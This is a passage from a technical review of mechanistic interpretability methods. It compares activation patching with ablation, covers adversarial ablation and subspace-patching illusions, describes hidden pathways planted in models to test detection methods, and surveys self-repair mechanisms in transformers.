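Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, works out exactly why patching and ablating the same component can disagree. The setting is a model that chooses between two answers by the sign of a score, to which several components add independently. Component i writes an amount αᵢ(x) along a fixed direction, and each unit of it changes the score by βᵢ. Take two prompts, A with a positive score and B with a negative one. Patching the component's value from A into the run on B changes B's score by

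βᵢ (αᵢ(A) − αᵢ(B))

Deleting the component's contribution on B changes the score by

−βᵢ αᵢ(B)

Patching measures the difference in a component's contribution between two prompts, while ablation measures its absolute contribution on one of them. The size of one effect doesn't limit the size of the other. For example, if a component adds 3 to the score on both prompts, patching it has no effect, but ablating it has a large one.

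The opposite case needs only two components. Let each add 1 to the score on A and −0.5 on B, with nothing else contributing:

| Run | First component | Second component | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, intact | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B, intact | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| B, one component patched from A | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, one component zeroed | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A, one component zeroed | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Patching either component reverses the answer on prompt B, but zeroing either one doesn't reverse the answer on either prompt. A researcher would therefore call both components decisive after using only patching, but dispensable after using only ablation. Nothing in this model reacts to the intervention, so a gap between patching and ablation results isn't by itself a sign of self-repair.

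Khemais found the same disagreement in a small trained transformer. Patching the output of its first MLP layer moved the score a median of 104% of the way to the other prompt's score and reversed the answer in 85% of cases. After ablation at the same place, the network still got 57% of the affected prompts right.

The more surprising result comes from two ablations of one network that both look complete. Khemais trained transformers to look up values in a short list of keys and values. The prompt shows either the key itself (format A) or a symbol that stands for the key under a fixed code (format B), which the network has to decode first. The network can err systematically by decoding a key in format A or by reading a coded symbol literally in format B.

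In one of five networks, removing a single direction from one head made the network decode needlessly on 93% of the format-A prompts tested, while it still got 96% of those in format B right. When the researcher also removed part of the same layer's MLP along with the head, the network got nearly all of format A right but read coded symbols literally on 98% of format-B prompts. The two results point to opposite conclusions about what the network does when it can't tell the formats apart, though each alone looks like a simple loss of that ability.

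The additive model explains how this can happen. Let g(A) and g(B) be the scores of the intact model. If an ablation removes everything that distinguishes the two prompts, both end up with the same score:

(g(A) + g(B)) / 2 − q

Here q is the average of what the removed components had contributed on A and on B. When q is zero, the shared score depends only on the prompts, so every complete ablation must cause the same error. But in the larger ablation, q had a size of 6.3 and the first term a size of 4.2, so q was large enough to reverse the sign. Because q depends only on the average contribution, replacing each component's value with its average over the two prompts, instead of deleting it, would make q zero in the additive model. At least part of the reversal therefore seems to come from the choice of replacement value.

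Real networks also depart from the additive model, because removing a head changes what the MLP in the same layer receives. Across 39 ablations, the larger this interaction was, the worse the additive model predicted the network's answers (a rank correlation of −0.83). A cutoff that separated good predictions from bad in the first 14 ablations failed on the other 25. Khemais found eight more reversals on a second task with a smaller network, but they occurred on only two of the 60 prompt pairs. All these networks are tiny and their tasks artificial, so it is unclear how common reversals are in language models.

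### Letting an opponent choose

A standard faithfulness test overwrites all the discarded parts at once. A dispute in early 2026 over circuits in weight-sparse transformers exposed a weakness in this method.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models at OpenAI in which most weights are exactly zero, about 999 in 1,000 in the sparsest ones. For each of 20 simple Python tasks, they then searched for the smallest set of nodes (neurons and similar units) that could do the task with every other node fixed at its mean activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with equal training loss, and ablating a circuit's nodes severely harmed performance on its task. One circuit estimated how deeply brackets were nested by averaging over the whole text, so the researchers correctly predicted that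 long lists would cause errors in the full model.

Jacob Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, largely reproduced the difference in size in two-layer models trained on simple stories, but found signs that the circuits were not what the models actually used. In one nonsensical test task, the circuit had to follow an opening such as "when rita went to the woods," with "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the ordinary task of predicting "she" or "he". Some nodes also had different roles in the circuit and in the full model. For example, one distinguished questions from statements only in the circuit.

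Another test used prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the next word should be "him". Drori searched for a circuit 100 times in the same model, changing only the random starting point and the order of the data, and kept the 77 searches that reached a low loss. All the search prompts named one male and one female person, so a circuit could succeed by predicting the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. Many circuits did this and failed when both people had the same gender, while the full model was right on 81% of those same-gender prompts.

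Drori replaced removed components with zeros, whereas Gao and colleagues used means, because zeros usually gave smaller circuits. Drori later wrote that means might have given more faithful circuits, while adding about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. A commenter reported generally finding smaller circuits with means in their own experiments. The critique is therefore strongest against searching for the smallest circuit under zero ablation. As Drori acknowledges, it has little bearing on whether sparse training is worthwhile.

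In the discussion under the post, a researcher who works on a related method suggested a cause. A search that can switch off any combination of nodes can pick important ones whose removals cancel out. If one node adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so both appear irrelevant. Removing only one would change the logit by 3 and show that they matter.

In an adversarial ablation, an opponent chooses which discarded parts to remove so as to do as much damage as possible. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) built a method around this idea in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They split the weight matrices of a 67-million-parameter language model into thousands of simple pieces, and trained a second network to estimate how much each piece matters at each token. A piece with an importance of 1 has to stay, while one with an importance of 0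 may be kept at any strength between 0 and 1. The opponent sets these strengths by gradient ascent to push the model's output as far as possible from the original. The pieces marked as important pass as an explanation only if the output still stays close to the original, so they must be enough whatever happens to the rest. In a post about the paper, the researchers wrote that the opponent had proved important for finding the pieces that mattered, and that this casts doubt on most other methods for finding circuits.

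The main objection is that an opponent can also break a faithful circuit by exploiting noise. Suppose 10,000 discarded parts each shift a logit by 0.01, half of them up and half down. Removing all of them leaves the logit unchanged, and removing a random half typically changes it by about 0.5. An opponent who removes only the parts that raise the logit lowers it by 50, although no single part matters. Interference weights are an obvious source of such small effects.

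The researcher who proposed the adversarial test for circuits raised this problem too, and recommended making the adversary use one choice for a whole batch of prompts so that it can't tune the noise to each prompt. Bushnaq and colleagues applied a restriction of this kind when they tested their model. Their result also depended on the number of gradient ascent steps. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. They describe their explanation as somewhat robust to about 20 steps and not at all robust to 160, but add that complete robustness wouldn't necessarily be desirable.

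An opponent also looks for states in which the network behaves badly, many of which training never covered. If a circuit survives, lucky cancellation no longer plausibly explains its score. A failure may mean that the opponent found a missing component, or that it combined thousands of small effects that never all push in the same direction in normal operation.

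## Can an intervention work through a path the model does not normally use?

A patch can switch on a connection that has no influence on the intact model's output, and so make the model give exactly the answer a researcher predicted. A short algebraic argument shows that this can happen, but it is less clear how often it does in ordinary language models. Nearly all of the evidence comes from activation patching, and only part of it applies to ablation.

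### Patching along one direction

A component usually carries several features at once, so researchers often patch a single direction in its activations and leave the rest alone. Let a be the activation on the prompt under study, a′ the activation on another prompt and v a vector of length 1. The patched activation is

a + (v·a′ − v·a) v

The dot product v·a measures how far a extends along v. The patch replaces a's component along v with that of a′ and leaves the rest of a unchanged.

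Researchers rarely know the direction v in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds it by gradient descent while the model's weights stay fixed. It adjusts v so that patching along v makes the model answer as if one property of the prompt, such as the order of two names, had the value it has in the other prompt.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how such a search can mislead. For the patch to work, the two prompts must differ along v, and the output must respond to changes along v. A direction that the model really uses has both properties, but a search can also combine two directions that have one each:

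- a disconnected direction n, along which the prompts differ but which no later layer reads;
- a dormant direction r, which later layers would respond to but along which the prompts don't differ.

Let n and r have length 1 and stand at right angles, let v = (n + r)/√2, and write s for the difference between the prompts along n. Since the prompts agree along r, their difference along v is s/√2, and the patch adds

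(s/√2) v = (s/2) n + (s/2) r

The first term, along n, has no effect on later layers. The second moves the activation along r, where no normal prompt moves it. Patching along n alone would therefore have no effect on later layers, and neither would patching along r alone, since the activation's component along r is the same for every normal prompt and the patch would leave it unchanged.

The smallest example in the paper is a network that turns a number x into three hidden values (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second plus the third. It copies x through the third unit, while the first unit is disconnected from the output and the second is dormant. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output from 1 to 5. Patching the third unit instead gives hidden values of (1, 0, 5) and the same output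 of 5, so a researcher who looks only at outputs can't tell the two patches apart.

MLP layers in transformers have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each layer has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its neuron activations have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues ran DAS on one such layer for the names task, to find a direction that carries the order of the two names. The layer lies between the heads that detect the repeated name and the heads that copy the other one, and Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it. For comparison, Makelov and colleagues also searched the residual stream just after this layer.

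| What they patched | Drop in the logit gap | Patches after which the model chose the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
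| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The logit gap is the right name's lead over the wrong one, so a drop of more than 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average. Patching the MLP direction removed almost half of the gap, but patching the whole layer, which contains that direction, made the model slightly more confident in the right name. Removing the disconnected part of the MLP direction also eliminated most of its effect. For the direction in the residual stream, the disconnected part is the part that the three main name-copying heads don't read, and removing it left nearly all of the direction's effect.

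Makelov and colleagues then replaced the MLP layer's weights with random matrices and found a direction with an even stronger effect. This kind of pathway can therefore exist even when the layer it runs through has not been trained. They expect similar directions in any MLP layer between two components when one passes a feature to the other through the residual stream. The layer's neuron activations will differ between prompts because the stream does, and its output matrix can write in every direction of the stream.

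### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that nothing forces activations from real inputs to avoid disconnected directions, so a direction that a model uses will often have a disconnected part too.

To show this, they apply the removal test to the third unit of the three-unit network, which really carries the signal. The output depends on the direction (0, 2, 1). The part of (0, 0, 1) along that direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a patch with this part alone has only 20% of the original effect. When the other input is 5, the output rises from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. The test would therefore classify the genuine pathway as an illusion.

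However, the 20% depends on how the researcher rescales the remaining vector. Without any rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the genuine one. If the researcher stretches the vector back to length 1, as the original code did, both directions keep 100%. Wu and colleagues expected stretching to make the genuine direction look worse, but the calculation gives the opposite. The removal test therefore can't identify the genuine pathway in this network either way. It did give different results for the two directions in GPT-2, so it is useful evidence there, but it doesn't define an illusion.

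The two groups also disagree about whether 46.7% is a large effect. Wu and colleagues point out that 4.2% of patches changed the chosen name, and conclude that the search found no relevant structure. A logit gap can halve without any visible change in behaviour, as when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued in the original paper that several components usually contribute to a behaviour, so one that removes half the gap matters, and three such components together would reverse the answer. The groups largely agree about the names task itself. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, a direction in the residual stream changed the answer as predicted in 70% of cases, and a direction in the MLP layer did so in 4%.

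In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues found directions that made a larger model, GPT-2 XL, give a wrong location for a landmark. They fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that a direction fitted this way may only return one known answer. In the conference version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. Atticus Geiger is an author of both that version and the reply by Wu and colleagues.

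The remaining disagreement is about how to describe the same numbers. One can describe the three-unit network as copying x once, or as computing x − x + x, with the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 contributing +x, the direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 contributing −x and the third unit contributing the last x. In the second description, the patch changes a signal that was already present but cancelled by another. Makelov and colleagues admit that they can't rule this out for the MLP layer, but they consider it unlikely because it would require strong signals to cancel almost exactly in layer after layer, and because the directions appear even with random weights.

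In both descriptions, the patch shows that the direction can control the output, but the intact model does not need the direction, because the contributions along the two diagonal directions cancel. The patch can therefore support a claim about how to steer the model, but not about how the model normally finds the answer.

### States that no prompt produces

A dormant direction matters only if an intervention creates a state that normal prompts don't. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show that this is hard to avoid. Suppose that the natural states of one class fill a disc of radius R. Take one state at its rightmost edge and another at its top, and combine the horizontal coordinate of the first with the vertical coordinate of the second. The result is at a distance of

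√(R² + R²) = √2 R

from the centre, about 41% beyond the edge. Each coordinate is within its normal range, but their combination never occurs. Grant and colleagues prove that with enough patches the same happens for every shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes.

They also measured three methods in language models: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with the reconstructions of a sparse autoencoder (a network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few features), and a variant of DAS. All three produced sets of states that differed from natural ones more than natural samples differed from each other.

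Such a divergence can be harmless, for example when the change doesn't affect later layers, or when they depend only on a value's sign and the sign stays the same. Grant and colleagues call a divergence pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, or if it changes behaviour in contexts that the experiment didn't cover. Whether a divergence counts as pernicious depends on the claim being tested, since a hidden pathway undermines a claim about the model's natural mechanism but not necessarily a claim about controlling the model.

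In their worked example, a state has four numbers (a, b, c, d) that feed three units:

- unit 1 = ReLU(0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)
- unit 2 = ReLU(b − 0.5)
- unit 3 = ReLU(a + b − c − d)

The network chooses class A if the units' sum is positive. The natural states of class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those of class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Unit 3 is inactive for all four states. Subtracting the average B state from the average A state gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding this difference to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). Units 1 and 2 are now inactive and unit 3 has the value 0.5, so the intervention makes the network choose A, but only through a unit that neither class naturally uses.

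The nearest mixture of natural A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). Moving the patched state there turns off unit 3, and the network no longer chooses A. But this point is also the mean of the two A states, and all three units are off there. Replacing the A states with their mean would therefore destroy the classification even though both belong to class A, so a state that lies between natural ones can still give a misleading result.

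To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a term to the loss that trains a DAS direction. For each patched state h, they compute a target h*, the average of natural states that already have the properties the patch should produce. The added term is

½ |h − h*|² − ½ cos(h, h*)

The loss term is small when the patched state is close to the target and points in the same direction. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, giving this term a small weight reduced the divergence without lowering the patch's success rate. On synthetic data, a version applied only to the directions carrying the relevant properties reduced the distance to natural states from 0.032 to 0.007. The directions found with this version also transferred better to groups of classes that the search had not used.

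The term penalises both harmless and pernicious divergence, and Grant and colleagues stress that a smaller divergence doesn't rule out an active hidden pathway. The target is also an average, which is another reason for caution, since in their own example the average of two A states is not an A state.

### Planting hidden pathways

Researchers can't check a detection method against an ordinary model, because nobody knows which of its successful patches work for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by adding hidden pathways to four trained models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used two tasks, in which the model chooses between "are" and "is" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", or between "he" and "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

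Each planted unit computes

ReLU(u·z − b)

Here z is the input to a later MLP layer at the last token, u is a chosen direction, and b is slightly larger than the highest value of u·z on any prompt in the benchmark. The unit is inactive on every benchmark prompt, so the model's answers stay the same. It activates only if an intervention pushes z further along u than any benchmark prompt does. Each experiment had 24 such units, half using directions along which z normally varies a lot and half using directions along which it hardly varies.

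The pathways came in four kinds, according to where the units sent their signal:

- silent: the new units write directly to the residual stream;
- hijack: they drive one existing neuron;
- distributed: they drive 64 existing neurons;
- in-range: they drive 128 existing neurons but keep each within the range it has on normal prompts, so that only the combination is abnormal.

Liu and Chen can switch the pathways off, so every intervention has a known explanation. They count a patch as a wrong-mechanism success if it gives the predicted answer with the pathways on but not with them off. They ran 1,405,500 interventions, including patches of whole states, additions of average differences and several kinds of DAS. One was a search restricted to avoid both the direction that DAS had found in the unmodified model and the main directions in which the activations vary.

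In Liu and Chen's tests, a patched state's distance from natural states was a poor way to identify wrong-mechanism successes. They scored each distance measure by the probability that it rates a random wrong-mechanism success as more abnormal than a random genuine one, so guessing scores 0.5. On the pronoun task, the patched state's distance to the nearest natural state and its distance from the plane through its neighbours both scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model. Neither measure scored above 0.62 on either task.

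Scores below 0.5 mean that interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism were closer to natural states than those that succeeded through the genuine one. Liu and Chen suggest that a small push along a planted pathway can change the answer, whereas the model's own mechanism often needs a large one. Distance also includes changes that no later layer uses. In a small synthetic network, a threshold that caught 90% of the pernicious cases also flagged at least 93% of the harmless ones.

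### Testing the later layers

Liu and Chen therefore look at what the later layers do with the patched state. Their method, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, has four steps:

1. On natural prompts, record the range of every MLP neuron after the patched layer, separately for each answer.
2. Run the intervention and note which answer the model prefers and by what margin in logits.
3. Repeat the run, but force every one of these neurons to stay within its range for that answer, one layer after another.
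4. Divide the loss of margin by the margin the model typically has on natural prompts.

Suppose a patched model favors "she" by 4 logits, the margin falls to 1 when the neurons are kept within their normal range, and a typical natural margin is 3. The contribution is then (4 − 1)/3 = 1, meaning that abnormal neuron activity added as much to the margin as a typical natural margin. A change that has no effect on later layers scores 0. The method requires natural prompts, but not knowledge of which pathways someone has planted.

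The method scored between 0.82 and 1.00 for silent, hijack and distributed pathways in every model. Liu and Chen point out that the result for silent pathways is almost circular, because a silent unit's normal range is zero and the method switches the unit off.

In-range pathways are a harder test because no single neuron leaves its range, so restricting the ranges changes little. On the three larger models, the method scored only 0.39 to 0.70 on these pathways. A variant first moves each layer's activity to the plane through its 30 nearest natural states. This raised the score to between 0.73 and 0.85 on both Pythia models and on Qwen's verb task, but only to 0.48 on Qwen's pronoun task and 0.57 on GPT-2's. The method also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it misses pathways through attention or at other positions. Forcing neurons into range can also cause self-repair in later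 components, which distorts the estimate.

DAS often used the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained it on the pronoun task with a silent, hijack or distributed pathway present, most of the margin came from that pathway in 81% to 100% of its successes across all four models. On the verb task, where the model's own signal is stronger, the share of such successes was at most 7% in GPT-2 but between 47% and 76% in Qwen. A high success rate for a learned direction therefore isn't evidence that the intact model uses that direction.

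In GPT-2, a penalty on abnormal activity in later layers cut the share of successful patches that depended on the planted pathways from nearly all to less than 5% on the pronoun task. The patches still succeeded in 87% to 89% of cases, down from 94% to 98%. The penalty did not solve this problem for the restricted search, which succeeded less often and still depended on the planted pathways in at least 92% of its successes.

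### How common are they in unmodified models?

In models without planted pathways, Liu and Chen counted the successful patches with a contribution above 1. With standard interventions, these made up at most 0.8% of successful patches in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none in Qwen. Liu and Chen also ran a restricted search that avoided the direction DAS had found and only one other main direction of variation. Even then, none of the 2,232 successful patches in Pythia-6.9B had a contribution above 1. The search succeeded in roughly a quarter to a third of its attempts, probably because the model's own signal extends over more directions than the search had to avoid.

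The same search gave a different result in Qwen. The contribution was above 1 in 49 of 154 successes (about 32%) on the verb task, 10 of 71 on the pronoun task, and none of 206 on the names task. All these cases occurred at the last token in one layer, where patching the whole state produced none. They involved neurons that are active on normal prompts but were pushed out of range by the patch, so they are not examples of silent units becoming active.

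On the verb task, the search succeeded in only 6% of its attempts, and 32% of those successes were suspicious, so suspicious cases make up about 2% of all attempts. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because confirming them would require turning off the suspected pathway, and an unmodified model has no switch for that.

The low figures for the other models are also limited by what the cutoff can detect. In models with planted pathways, the same cutoff caught 80% to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes for silent, hijack and distributed pathways, but at most 2.6% for in-range pathways. The low figures therefore suggest that standard patches rarely depend on individual neurons leaving their normal range, but they provide almost no evidence about whether patches depend on unusual combinations of normal values.

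Counts from a single experiment can also be unstable. Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 experiment with planted pathways, using the same code and settings but a different graphics processor. The number of successes that worked through the wrong mechanism fell from 246 of 1,024 to 66 of 853, because small numerical differences led the search to different directions.

### When a part has a larger effect than the whole

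Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, use a comparison that doesn't require defining normal activity. They patch the whole state at the place where DAS found its direction. This patch isn't learned, so its effect shows what the network itself passes on from that place.

Let Δ be the difference between the states on the two prompts, and let w describe how strongly the output score responds to each number in the state. For small changes,

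effect of the whole state = w·Δ

effect of a direction d = (w·d)(d·Δ)

Added up over a complete set of perpendicular directions, the second expression gives the first. A single direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the others together push the output back. The largest possible effect of one direction is

½ (w·Δ + |w||Δ|)

and it belongs to the direction halfway between w and Δ. In the three-unit network, patching from 5 into 1 gives w = (0, 2, 1) and Δ = (4, 0, 4). The whole state raises the output by 4, but the best single direction raises it by about 8.3, to a value that neither input produces. If w and Δ are perpendicular, the whole state has no effect at all, while the halfway direction still has one. Tanyel and Ayvaz identify this case with the illusion that Makelov and colleagues described.

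A search whose loss falls as the effect grows will move towards the halfway direction, whether or not the model uses it. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on up to 90 tasks in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They began with the last state before the output. Patching that whole state must reproduce the other prompt's answer scores exactly, so it provides a known reference.

DAS with cross-entropy, the usual training loss for language models, exceeded the reference in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases where some direction could. Its effect was typically 1.6 to 3 times as large as the reference, depending on the model. The researchers then repeated the search from the same random directions with a squared error that penalised any departure from the reference, and the median distance from the reference fell to 3.0%. Most of the excess therefore came from the search's training objective.

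In six smaller models, DAS with cross-entropy had a larger effect than patching the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 places. For example, when Qwen2.5-0.5B judged a movie review, patching the whole state at the verb in layer 10 moved the answer 9% as far as replacing the entire review did, while patching the learned direction moved it 86% as far. At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output even though patching the whole state had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with another part of the sentence. Most of these DAS effects were small, and the median was 4% of the effect of replacing the input.

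These inflated effects are far more common than the out-of-range activity that Liu and Chen found. The two results are compatible because patching a direction can have a larger effect than patching the whole activation, even when every neuron stays within its range. Also, about 58% of the total excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz held fixed the attention patterns after the patch, and Hidden-Pathway Contribution doesn't restrict attention. An inflated effect shows that the learned direction does more than the network does at that place, but it doesn't show which pathway is responsible.

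### From patching to ablation

The algebra of the illusion applies directly to ablating a direction. To remove v from an activation, a researcher subtracts (v·a) v. If the activation has the value t along the disconnected direction n and zero along the dormant direction r, this subtraction adds

−(t/2) n − (t/2) r

and so moves the activation along r, just as a patch does. For x = 5, the three-unit network has hidden values (5, 0, 5). Ablating the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes them to (2.5, −2.5, 5), and the output falls from 5 to 0. The direction looks completely necessary. But zeroing the first two units together, which removes this direction and more, leaves the output at 5. Replacing the value along the direction with its average has the same problem, because the output then becomes the average of x instead of the current x.

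Makelov and colleagues used nearly this operation in GPT-2 XL to make the model state false facts. They let v have any length, so the subtraction could remove more than the activation contained. In a range of middle layers, the operation worked about as well as an established weight-editing method. Without the disconnected part of v, its success score fell below 0.001 out of 1. But they were trying to change the model's answer, so they didn't test whether a direction was necessary for anything.

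Ablating a whole component avoids this problem because it overwrites the disconnected and dormant directions together. It can still create an abnormal state for later layers, and the disc argument gives an idea of how abnormal. Suppose the component controls the horizontal coordinate of a state and other components control the vertical one. Replacing the component's value with one from another prompt can put the state up to √2 radii from the disc's centre, while replacing it with the average keeps the state inside the disc. If the disc has radius 1 and its centre has a horizontal coordinate of 5, replacing the value with zero puts the state at least five radii from the centre.

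None of these studies tested whether ordinary ablations activate hidden pathways. Liu and Chen only inserted or added values derived from other prompts, and never set a component to zero or to its mean. Their definition of a wrong-mechanism success also requires a predicted answer, such as "she" instead of "he". Researchers usually predict only that an ablation will make the model do worse, which can happen for many reasons. They could still run an ablation with the planted pathways on and off and compare the two drops in performance.

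None of these studies compared separately trained copies of a model. Liu and Chen's three seeds changed the prompts, the planted directions and the starting point of the search, but not the model's original weights. The experiment with random MLP weights shows that a dormant direction can exist without training, but it doesn't show how much the response to such a direction would differ between two training runs.

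## When other parts compensate for a removal, was that response trained?

Removing a component often does less damage than the loss of its own contribution would suggest, because the remaining components respond in a way that restores part of the behaviour. Researchers call this self-repair. A language model in normal use never loses an attention head, so it isn't obvious how training could have produced a safety mechanism for that loss. If training did shape the response, it is part of how the model works; otherwise, a component's measured importance depends partly on an accident.

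### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues found an early case in the names circuit of GPT-2 small. Three "name mover" heads copy the right name to the output. When the researchers ablated all three, the model still favoured the right name because other heads, which they called backup name movers, contributed more.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* measures this effect. The intact model favours the right name by 2.57 logits, and removing the three name movers lowers this lead only to 2.29. The direct contribution of eight backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68 logits. When the researchers also held the backup heads at their normal outputs, the lead shrank by a further 0.57 logits, so the rise helps preserve the answer.

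*The Hydra Effect* reports the same pattern in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, on 1,209 prompts that ask for facts. The researchers replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output on other prompts. In their examples, one later attention layer then contributed more. The late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the most likely token, lowered it less. When they replaced a middle layer's output, these two reactions together restored about 70% of the lost logits.

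A toy network in the same paper separates the two reactions. The output is y = x + f, where x normally equals the input signal u and an ablation sets x to zero. Either of these rules for f leaves y unchanged by the ablation:

- erasure: f = −x;
- self-repair in the narrow sense: f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise.

Under erasure, f depends on x on every normal input, so the response always affects the training loss. Under the second rule, normal inputs only use the case x = u, so the other case never affects the loss and is a dormant pathway. The question is which rule better describes real models.

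### Normalisation enlarges what remains

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) extended the study of self-repair from selected prompts to ordinary text. They ablated single heads in several model families, using values from unrelated text, and measured how the rest of the model responded by subtracting the change in the head's direct effect from the change in the correct token's logit. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes the model did better without the head. They concluded that a single mechanism was unlikely to explain self-repair.

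One mechanism can compensate for a removal without any change in the output of the other heads or neurons. Just before the model's final step, LayerNorm (the usual normalisation) subtracts the mean of the numbers in the residual stream and divides them by their standard deviation. Suppose the stream has four numbers. One head writes (1, −1, 0, 0), everything else together writes (3, −3, 2, −2), and the score is the first number minus the second after normalisation.

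| Run | Stream | Divisor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | (4, −4, 2, −2) | 3.16 | 2.53 |
| Head removed, old divisor | (3, −3, 2, −2) | 3.16 | 1.90 |
| Head removed, new divisor | (3, −3, 2, −2) | 2.55 | 2.35 |

The head contributed 0.63, but removing it causes a drop of only 0.18. The other components' outputs don't change, and their contributions grow only because the divisor is smaller. This happens when the head's output points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream. Removing a head whose output strongly opposed the rest could make the divisor larger and shrink the other contributions.

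With S as the old divisor and S′ as the new one, the general rule for a head with no later components to influence is

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × old logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

In real models the divisor changes much less, but the logits are larger. Rushing and Nanda point out that if the old divisor is 1.02 times the new one, a gap of 10 logits between two tokens grows by 0.2, while a head's direct effect is often notable at 1 logit. They examined one head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest. The divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with values from other text, on 99% when they used means and on 100% when they used zeros. Zeroing another head in the last layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had supported that token. Normalisation had to be the cause, because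 no later head or MLP could have reacted.

They estimate that LayerNorm offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect across many layers. The figure is rough because they limited each token's share to between 0% and 100% to keep extreme values from dominating the average. They note that a 30% average could also mean LayerNorm outweighs the head's whole effect in about 30% of cases.

The division behind this rescaling follows a fixed formula, so training did not shape the rescaling as a response to missing heads. Any model with the same normalisation will have it, although its size depends on how well a head's output aligns with the rest of the stream. It explains only part of self-repair. *Conditional Co-Ablation* found that the backup heads kept about 80% of their growth in importance when the divisors were held at their values from the intact model.

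### Components that subtract less

Rushing and Nanda traced another part of self-repair to neurons that oppose the removed head. Suppose a head adds x to a logit, and a later neuron that reads the head's output adds −0.7x. Removing the head also removes the neuron's −0.7x, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. The neuron seems to compensate only because it stops subtracting.

For one head tested in Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Different neurons compensated on different prompts, and in Pythia-160M no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Roughly 40% of the neurons in the last MLP layer also changed a little, and many of these changes cancelled out, so the opposing neurons are only part of the explanation.

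*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason why training would produce components that counteract each other. The paper studies copy-suppression heads, which attend to the name the model is about to predict and lower its logit. In the four smallest of six Pythia models, the correct name's lead overshoots its final value in the middle layers and then falls. Across training checkpoints, suppression strength broadly tracked the size of this overshoot.

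This fits the idea that training built the suppression to correct the overshoot. If so, these heads' reaction to an ablation is a by-product of a function that affected the loss on normal text. But the researchers observed the two quantities together without changing either. The overshoot also disappears if the right name's score is compared with the average score of all other tokens instead of the wrong name's score.

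They also split the compensation into parts that sum exactly to the total. When they zeroed the ten heads in GPT-2 XL that contributed most to retrieving the right name, the compensation was 0.97 logits. Of this, 0.32 came from weaker suppression, 0.51 from the net change in all other heads and MLP layers, and most of the small remainder from normalisation.

The Pythia results show how much these parts can differ between models that do the task equally well. All six models learned from the same data in the same order and choose the right name on at least 99% of prompts. The table gives results for four of the models, in logits, after ablations that removed similar amounts of direct contribution.

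| Model size | Contribution removed | Weaker suppression | Other heads and MLPs | Normalisation | Fall in the right name's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

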